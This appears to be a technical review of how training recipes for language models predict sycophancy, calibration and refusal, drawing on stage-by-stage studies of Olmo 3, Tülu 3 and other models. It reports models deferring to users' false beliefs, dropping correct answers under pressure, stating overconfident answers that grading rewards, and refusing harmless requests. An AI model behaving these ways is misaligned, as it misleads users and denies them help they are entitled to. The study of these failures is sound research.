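# How Well Training Recipes Predict Sycophancy, Calibration and Refusal in Language Models

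## Training recipes, the behaviors measured, and what counts as a prediction

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in several stages, and its training recipe consists of the model's size, the data used at each stage, and the training objectives, including their order and settings. Developers choose these mostly to improve capabilities such as mathematics and coding, but the choices also affect how much the model flatters users or sides with them when they are wrong (sycophancy), how closely its confidence matches how often it is right (calibration), and which requests it declines (refusal).

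This report examines what someone can say about a model's behavior from its training recipe alone. A developer has only the recipe before paying for a training run. An outside reviewer can be in the same position afterwards, because technical reports often cover the recipe and capability scores but leave out behavior. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

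### The stages of a recipe

Most developers disclose only parts of their recipes. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage of training models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) did the same for every stage after pretraining, starting from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose pretraining data are not public.

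Pretraining comes first and uses most of the compute. The model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of general text, which for Olmo 3 was up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had no dedicated training as an assistant.

Mid-training continues the same next-token objective on a smaller, selected mix. Olmo 3's mix had 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code. It included about 6 billion tokens of instruction data, 1.1 billion of them from the Tülu 3 instruction set, as well as reasoning traces written by other models. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore processed a good deal of assistant-style text before assistant training officially begins, so researchers cannot simply attribute any sycophancy they find in it to web text. A short stage of training on long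 documents then increases how much text the model can handle at once.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Lambert and colleagues used 939,344 prompts, about 12 percent of them on safety and on requests a model should turn down. The set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had about 2.27 million examples, about 4 percent of them on safety. Other models, known as teacher models, wrote many of the responses in both sets. The student model learns a teacher's writing style along with what the teacher got right.

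Preference optimization trains a model on prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. The most common method here, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares how far training has raised or lowered the probability of each response relative to the starting model, and widens the gap in favor of the chosen one. What the model learns therefore depends on who wrote the responses and who sorted them. Lambert and colleagues collected four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate them for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the best mean rating became the chosen one, and a randomly picked lower-rated response became the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues did not use a judge. They had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write every chosen response and a much weaker model from the same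 family, Qwen3 0.6B, write every rejected one, a method called delta learning.

A test on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model shows how much the contrast matters. Training it to imitate the chosen responses alone lowered its average over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while training on the same responses in pairs raised the average to 72.9. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers faster, uses a different blend of data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. Because the data vary this much, a reviewer who knows only that a model was trained with "DPO" knows little about its recipe.

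The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes answers, a program checks them, and training reinforces the ones that pass. In Tülu 3, the roughly 30,000 prompts covered school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. A correct answer received a reward of 10 and a wrong one received 0, while a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues used about 105,000 prompts, dropped the penalty and added general chat. A program often can't check chat responses, so another language model graded them between 0 and 1. These grades are judgments of quality, much like the ratings behind Tülu 3's preference pairs, so RLVR can also affect how a model behaves in conversation.

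Even a complete recipe does not fully determine the resulting model. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage of their 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that set things like the order of the data, and got benchmark averages of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter model gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1. The team kept the best run at each size. Differences like these limit how precise any forecast from a recipe can be. However, the averages cover mostly capability tests, and the spread for sycophancy or calibration alone could well be different.

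### How researchers measure the behaviors

"Sycophancy" covers several behaviors, and the three most used benchmarks measure different ones. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied all three to the checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller open model, SmolLM3. Their set-up shows how each benchmark works.

Perez and colleagues' opinion test measures deference. A user gives a short biography and some core beliefs, then asks a question about politics, philosophy or language research with two possible answers. The score is the share of responses that match the view the user would be expected to hold. None of the questions has a correct answer. A model that chose at random would agree with the user about half the time, so a score of 50 percent is not evidence of deference.

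SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues, measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer to a factual question. The user objects in four steps of increasing force: a plain objection, an appeal to authority, a justification and finally a citation. Dropping a correct answer for a wrong one counts as regressive sycophancy. Moving from a wrong answer to a right one counts as progressive sycophancy, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their scores because it is not clearly a fault. The question set contains 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions.

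Blank and colleagues built a similar test using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly at the first attempt. This control is useful because without it, a stronger model would get more of the hard questions right and so have a different set of answers to defend in the second round. However, the common set probably leans towards easy questions. They averaged the results over eleven wordings of the objection. Some wordings cause far more reversals than others, so percentages from the two tests are not comparable.

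ELEPHANT, the benchmark of Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, deals with conversations in which the user states no checkable belief at all. Its basis is the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of "face", the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. A response is socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face to excess, and the benchmark covers four ways of doing so:

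- validation, where the response affirms the user's feelings and perspective;
- indirectness, where it hedges instead of giving clear guidance;
- framing, where it accepts a doubtful premise in the user's question;
- moral sycophancy, where it takes the user's side in a conflict whichever side that is.

The prompts include requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. GPT-4o labels each response, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time on every dimension they checked. For the first three dimensions, the score is the model's rate minus the rate among human replies to the same prompts, so a score of zero means the model is as affirming as people are. For the one dataset without human replies, a fixed rate of 50 percent replaces the human rate. The moral score uses pairs of posts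 that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong has no consistent moral view of the conflict, regardless of which view is right.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of this behavior can be welcome, since validation may comfort a person who needs it. Yang and colleagues report models' rates without subtracting the human ones, and their summary score leaves out the moral dimension. Their ELEPHANT figures are therefore useful for comparing checkpoints, but they do not show how much more often a model behaves this way than a human adviser does.

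To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was in it. The confidence can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or from a statement in words ("I am 80 percent sure"). Users also infer the model's confidence from hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that these signals are not interchangeable, and a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another.

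The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it is 90 percent confident and gets 45 right, which is 75 percent, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 it is 60 percent confident and gets 26 right, which is 65 percent, a gap of 0.05. The result is

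ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

The best possible ECE is zero, but a model can reach it without helping users tell doubtful answers from solid ones. This model got 71 of 100 answers right, so its ECE would have been zero if it had given every answer a confidence of 71 percent. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify.

A model should decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including those that merely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer process. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Refusal needs two measures because a single score doesn't separate over-refusal from answering harmful requests. A model that declines 95 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones handles 87.5 percent correctly on average, and so does a model that declines 80 percent of harmful requests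 and 5 percent of harmless ones, but the first refuses more harmless requests and the second answers more harmful ones.

The safety score in Tülu 3 can hide whether a model also refuses harmless requests. Lambert and colleagues average six tests, four of which contain only harmful requests. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that resemble them, and WildJailbreakTest has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent on the first four tests and 44 percent on XSTest. Its average over all six would be between 82 and 89 percent, depending on whether WildJailbreakTest's harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally or by number. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 85.5. Its 93.3 on XSTest shows that it does not refuse everything, but the average alone is not enough to tell. Measuring how a recipe affects refusal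 therefore requires separate rates for harmful and harmless requests.

### What counts as a prediction

A claim that a recipe "predicts" a behavior may concern the average effect of a choice across many models, such as whether preference optimization tends to raise sycophancy. Such an average can be real and still be a poor guide to the next model. In the nine comparisons by Yang and colleagues, the preference stage raised the sycophancy score in four, so applying one rule to all nine would have given the wrong answer for several.

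Another kind of claim concerns a single lineage, the series of checkpoints that leads from a base model to its released version. A developer tests the SFT checkpoint and infers how the final model will behave. This is useful, but most of the training time has passed by then. The base-model stages took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues spent on their first 32-billion-parameter Think model. An obvious alternative forecast is that nothing will change after the early checkpoint. If all models score between 80 and 95 percent on some test, an early checkpoint's score will be close to the final model's almost regardless of the training in between.

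The hardest case is a forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet. Developers already make such forecasts for capabilities. To choose the pretraining mix for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, fitted formulas that link the mix to performance on each task, and picked the mix with the best predicted average. When they tested the resulting web mix on billion-parameter models, average performance improved, although 13 of 54 tasks got worse. They measured the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which changes smoothly even in very small models. Capitulation and refusal are harder to forecast this way, because a tiny base model cannot hold the conversation that would reveal them.

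One way to study training recipes is to gather a few dozen released models, note their recipes and look for correlations with behavior. Among the released models that Blank and colleagues tested, the larger ones were often more sycophantic. A smaller version of a given model would not necessarily be less sycophantic, because large models may also differ in how much data they get and in how developers finish training them, and any of these differences could be the cause. The correlation can still provide a first guess about another ordinary release, as long as the new model was trained in much the same way as those tested. A developer who wants to predict the effect of changing one part of a recipe needs an experiment that changed only that part.

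Blank and colleagues also ran such an experiment. They held the starting checkpoint and the prompts fixed and changed only the pair of teacher models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses. In one case they swapped only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", and the student's capitulation rate fell from 35 percent to 0.6 percent. Nothing else differed, so the labels must have caused the drop.

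Studies in this literature commonly use three measures of success. One is R², which applies to quantities such as a sycophancy rate and is the share of the variation between cases that a fitted formula accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the formula does no better than predicting the average every time. In the teacher experiment, a line predicting the students' sycophancy rates from the ratio of the two teachers' rates had an R² of 0.76. That figure comes from the same models used to fit the line. On new models, R² could be lower and can even fall below zero.

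AUROC applies to events that either happen or do not. It is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the event happened than to a random case where it did not, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. The model in the calibration example scores only about 0.56 when its confidence is used to predict which answers are right. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged, even if the new probabilities are misleading.

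The Brier score is sensitive to the exact probabilities forecast. It is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who always forecasts 50 percent scores 0.25. A forecaster can score much better than that by knowing only how common a behavior is. If it occurs in one case out of ten, forecasting 10 percent every time scores 0.09.

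## What theory says a recipe should do

One way to forecast a model's behavior before training is to work out which behavior the training objective rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

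### How a reward changes the rate of agreement

RLHF raises the average reward but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the responses have changed, multiplied by a weight β. A small β lets training move the model a long way. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this weight, so their formulas multiply the reward by β where the ones below divide by it.)

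The best possible trade-off has an exact form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z is the starting model's average of exp(reward/β) and makes the probabilities add up to one. In this ideal case, training only reweights responses that the starting model could already give. The inventors of DPO derived it from the same objective, so the formula also describes what DPO aims for, with a reward implied by the preference pairs.

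To find the new rate of agreement with a user's false belief, one averages exp(reward/β) over the starting model's responses, counting only those that agree, and divides by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves

change in agreement = Cov(agreement, exp(reward/β)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's responses. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing responses carry more weight, on average, than correcting ones. If β is large compared with the rewards, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, and the formula reduces to

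change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) × gap/β,

where p is the starting rate of agreement and the gap is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones. This is the mean-gap condition: under weak optimization, sycophancy rises if the gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

Suppose that the starting model agrees with a false belief in 20 percent of its responses, that agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting, and that β is 0.5. Each agreeing response then gains a relative weight of exp(1), or about 2.72, and the new rate is

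0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 0.40.

If agreeing earns 0.5 less, the relative weight is exp(−1), or about 0.37, and the new rate is

0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.

(The approximation gives 36 and 4 percent.) Sycophancy doubles in one case and falls by more than half in the other, even though the algorithm, the value of β and the starting model are the same. The name of a preference method is therefore not enough to predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall.

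The size of the change also depends on the starting rate, because training amplifies agreement that is already there. With the same gap of +0.5, a model that agrees 1 percent of the time ends up at 2.7 percent, while one that agrees half the time ends up at 73 percent. Stronger optimization also increases the change. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 in the original example raises agreement to 97 percent.

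Stronger optimization can turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing responses always earn a reward of 1, while correcting responses usually earn 0 but occasionally earn much more. Suppose one correction in a hundred earns 10, so that corrections average 0.1. Starting from 20 percent agreement, a β of 10 raises the rate to 21 percent. Stronger optimization, with a β of 1, cuts it to 0.3 percent, because the exponential gives the rare high-reward corrections far more weight. Mean rewards are a poor guide in such cases, so a forecaster needs to know the upper tail of the reward distribution.

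The covariance formula holds for any behavior we can score, including refusal. Training should raise over-refusal if refusals of harmless requests carry more weight than answers to them. This difference in weight could have a different sign for harmful requests, so a forecast of refusal needs the difference for both kinds of request.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Reward models are usually based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the responses' scores. If people's preferences fit this model and the data are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that labelers choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. The gap of 0.5 in the example means that labelers choose the agreeing response about 62 percent of the time, so this modest preference is enough to double the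 rate of sycophancy.

The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not always determine whether the reward favors agreement or correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction. When real preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds and the learned gap can have opposite signs, although a large enough bias among labelers still determines the sign of the learned gap.

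Labelers might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If they are right, a recipe's choice of labelers is worth knowing. They also point out that collecting prompts from both sides of a debate would not remove the bias, since labelers can favor whichever view the user expresses.

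To see how often reward models favor agreement, they took factual questions and added either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, with similar results for all three reward models. The estimate is rough because the instructions may also have changed the tone of the responses, and a reward model could be scoring an encouraging style as well as agreement. The reward models are also smaller than those large developers can use.

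A second experiment tested whether the sign of the gap predicts how optimization changes sycophancy. The team sampled several responses per prompt from a different model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. This supports the theory, but the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the responses, so the design guaranteed some of the match. More independent evidence comes from a single pair of models. A released model trained with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the SFT model it came from. This could happen even if only a minority of prompts had a positive gap, because prompts with large gaps, and those on which the starting model is sycophantic only some of the time, contribute most to the average.

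Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction: subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) among agreeing and correcting responses, the penalty is

λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the example it equals 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 20 percent. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result, so it disturbs the rest of the training as little as possible. It does nothing about sycophancy that was already in the starting model. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false. Computing a separate penalty for each prompt would be too expensive, so they propose a single average one. They have not trained a model with it, though they cite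 an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when choosing among sampled responses.

All of these formulas assume that the reward model has learned from unlimited comparisons and that training reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training meets neither condition and that this could change the predicted effects.

### How grading affects guessing and stated confidence

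For calibration, the important choice is how training scores a wrong answer compared with no answer. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) observes that a guess never scores worse than abstaining under this rule, and scores better on average whenever it has any chance of being right. The RLVR reward in Tülu 3 creates the same incentive to guess unless abstaining earns something.

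Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular ones they reviewed use right-or-wrong grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess, even if no single training stage penalizes abstention. This is a claim about how developers behave and does not follow from the mathematics.

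Right-or-wrong grading also affects the confidence one would infer from asking a model the same question repeatedly. Suppose a model gives answer A 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time, and these match the chances that each is correct. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, whereas always answering A would average 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, which makes it look certain even though it is still wrong 40 percent of the time. The reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states in words, so the theory doesn't predict whether that will rise or fall.

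Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. The penalty rises to 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0, there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

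If training always uses the same penalty, the model learns only one threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as a limit of earlier methods, some of which trained a separate model for each penalty. A stated confidence is more flexible because users can apply their own thresholds to it. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how the two approaches connect. If the scores are multiplied by 1 − t, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. The model states a confidence q and counts as answering whenever q is at least t. A correct answer then earns an average of q − q²/2 over all thresholds from 0 to 1, and a wrong one earns −q²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

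Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with exactly this reward. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its honest confidence, whatever answer it gives. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving its most likely answer. For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 70 percent earns 0.49 on average, while stating 100 percent or 40 percent earns 0.40. In the paper's experiments, a model trained this way had an ECE of 0.03 on a question-answering set, against 0.37 for one trained on correctness alone.

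Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model can earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. This seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where training on the Brier score alone reduced accuracy from 9 percent to zero, with an ECE of only 0.05.

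The choice of scoring rule also matters. Log loss penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Used alone, it also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. If the reward is correctness minus log loss, an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right and honestly stated confidence earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that suitable scoring rules with bounded penalties avoid this problem. Their proof concerns the optimum of the reward and does not guarantee that confidence will stay honest on kinds of questions absent from training.

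### Which training keeps a model calibrated

There are reasons to expect pretrained models to give calibrated answers, even though pretraining does not explicitly train for calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the share of answers in the largest group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

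Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from cross-entropy, the log loss on each next token, which pretraining and SFT minimize. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on some set of questions and right 60 percent of the time. If each answer is treated only as right or wrong, the model's average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60 percent would reduce that to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

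The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed, because it has to start shifting probabilities from the first token. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less plausible for a mathematics problem that the model solves by writing out steps, since the final answer depends on steps it has not yet written.

Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a model trained only with cross-entropy, through pretraining or SFT, will be calibrated when it answers directly. They see no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, although their theory does not rule it out. They also expect step-by-step reasoning to disrupt calibration, even in a base model.

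More than 650 evaluations tested these predictions, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the smallest did about as well as the largest. Many of the assistant models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one lineage built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version with DPO added. Base models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up well under 100 percent of their sampled answers.

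A further experiment suggests a way to forecast calibration without knowing any correct answers. The team trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this accurately, the model tended to be well calibrated. The method requires a trained base model, so it can't replace a forecast made before pretraining.

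Only the equivalence between calibration and loss has a full proof, and the other steps rest on weaker results and on the experiments. The theory covers sampled confidence but doesn't address confidence stated in words. It also applies only to questions resembling the training data. That could be a problem for SFT, where other models write many of the responses, so training with cross-entropy would push the student to match the distribution of its teachers' answers, including their mistakes.

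A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues show that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated base model's error rate will be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. This is a numerical forecast, but making it requires access to the pretraining data and a count of how often each fact occurs.

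### The inputs a forecaster would need

Technical reports seldom contain the quantities these results require. A recipe might include the preference method and the value of β but not how much reward the model gets for agreeing with the user. Even calibration scores are rare, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that they would be easy to compute on most existing benchmarks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed how RLHF had affected calibration, but later releases did not include this comparison.

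Public preference data do not necessarily solve this. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for what made Olmo 3 more sycophantic during its DPO stage. A language model judge and classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected very little sycophancy in the preference pairs. Removing 30,000 pairs that one classifier had flagged reduced the trained model's sycophancy only slightly. For pairs written by two teacher models, Blank and colleagues found that the ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates was a better guide, but calculating it requires testing the teachers.

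Starting rates also require testing, because the relevant starting point is usually an SFT checkpoint that most developers never release. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the lineages it covers already deferred to users and gave in to objections before post-training, so it would be wrong to assume that the rate is close to zero.

Grading rules are the easiest of these inputs to publish, and Lambert and colleagues published theirs for Tülu 3. For mathematics, one sentence can state the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. When a language model grades open-ended chat, as in Olmo 3's final stage, the effective rule depends on which answers that model tends to score higher. A forecaster would have to test whether the grader gives a higher score to an honest "I don't know" or to a confident mistake.

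## Sycophancy measured stage by stage in open models

Researchers who have a model's intermediate checkpoints can measure its sycophancy after each training stage without knowing the reward. Four groups published such measurements in 2026, and all found some form of sycophancy before preference optimization began. They disagree about how much preference optimization adds. The sharpest disagreement is about the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which two groups tested at the same three checkpoints.

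### Sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on three model families, which gives nine comparisons between an SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned checkpoint that follows it. In every comparison the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92 percent of the later checkpoint's sycophancy score. Preference optimization raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimization is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

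Three of the four increases were in Olmo 3, whose score rose on all three benchmarks. The fourth was in Tülu 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 percent. SmolLM3 had no increases. The effect of the stage therefore seems to depend on the recipe, and an average over the nine comparisons hides this.

The 92 percent figure may also overstate the importance of the SFT stage. On the opinion test, Olmo 3 scored 79.6 percent after SFT and 93.5 percent at the end of training, so the SFT checkpoint had 85 percent of the final score. But random answers would score 50 percent. If we count only agreement above that level, the SFT checkpoint had 29.6 of the final 43.5 points, or 68 percent.

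SFT itself increased social sycophancy and agreement with opinions but reduced capitulation on factual questions. On ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy, the three base models scored between 41 and 53 percent and the SFT checkpoints between 75 and 84. Agreement with opinions rose from about 72 percent to between 80 and 92. The base models gave up correct answers to factual questions in 59 to 78 percent of trials, and all three SFT checkpoints did so less often.

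The base-model figures call for some caution. A base model has no chat format, so Yang and colleagues gave it plain text to continue. In the capitulation test, the text after an objection ended with the label "Revised Answer:", which may prompt a change. On ELEPHANT, only 15 to 48 percent of the base models' responses passed a filter for coherence and relevance. For SmolLM3, SFT lowered capitulation relative to the base model but raised it relative to a checkpoint between the base model and SFT. That checkpoint gave up only 24.5 percent of its correct answers, against 53.4 percent after SFT.

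Summary scores can hide large changes during preference optimization. Tülu 3's average on ELEPHANT fell by 0.8 points at this stage, but that average excludes how often its replies to the Reddit posts avoided clear guidance, which rose from 67 to 83 percent. Olmo 3's replies to the same posts also avoided clear guidance more often, up from 66 to 84 percent, but the share that accepted the poster's framing fell from 88 to 70 percent.

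To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction in each final model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing. They then measured how far the examples in each training set lay along that direction. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average in two of the three families, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

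This is weak evidence about causes, because the number of examples is a poor predictor of how strongly a stage changes a behavior. For example, Blank and colleagues nearly eliminated capitulation by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, without changing any responses. The evidence is weakest for Olmo 3, because its preference examples scored higher than its SFT examples and adding the direction to its activations hardly made its answers more sycophantic.

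Blaming SFT is also problematic because the teacher models that wrote many of the SFT responses had usually been through preference optimization themselves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sycophancy they find after SFT could have come from the teachers' preference optimization.

### Firmness and push

A model that rarely changes its answer may be resistant to influence, or it may have started out very sure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, distinguished these two cases. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability of every option, first with the question alone and then with a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" in front of it.

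Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one before the suggestion appears:

firmness = ln(probability of own answer) − ln(probability of suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this lead. A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness.

Suppose a base model's correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.0 in log probability, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely. A user's suggestion shifts the model 1.5 toward the wrong answer, which now leads by 0.5, so the model switches. After post-training, the correct answer leads by 3.0, or about 20 to 1, and the same suggestion shifts the model by 2.0. The correct answer still leads by 1.0, so the model keeps it. The post-trained model would score as less sycophantic on a test that counted changed answers, although the user's opinion influenced it more.

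The numbers in this example are invented, but Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Post-training made the typical lead of a model's favorite answer over the runner-up 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the lineage and the question set. Post-trained models therefore switched answers less often than their base models when a suggestion came with the question, even though the suggestions pushed them no less. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) similarly concluded in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer in their answers and does little to reduce how hard a suggestion pushes them.

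A model that changes its answers less often also keeps more of its wrong ones, so greater firmness is not always an improvement. The released models typically gave their top answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Olmo 2 Instruct, for example, got only 57 percent right on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A low rate of changed answers could therefore reflect poor calibration.

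Base models already defer to what a prompt claims, and they give more weight to some speakers than to others. Yao and colleagues used ten pairs of sentences, such as a claim from a professor and the same claim from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and compared how strongly each sentence pushed a model toward the answer it named. The base model and the released model trained from it ranked the pair the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Some of the push does not depend on trust in the speaker, because merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of the professor's claim. Post-training greatly increased the extra weight given to a professor or the user in Olmo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the models built on Llama 3.1, which include Tülu 3.

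Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy...*. They gave similar cues to base and instruction-tuned models from five families and found that the cues hardly swayed the base models. Yao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because sycophancy was measured by changed answers. That explanation seems incomplete, because in Yao and colleagues' own data the base models changed answers more often than the models trained from them.

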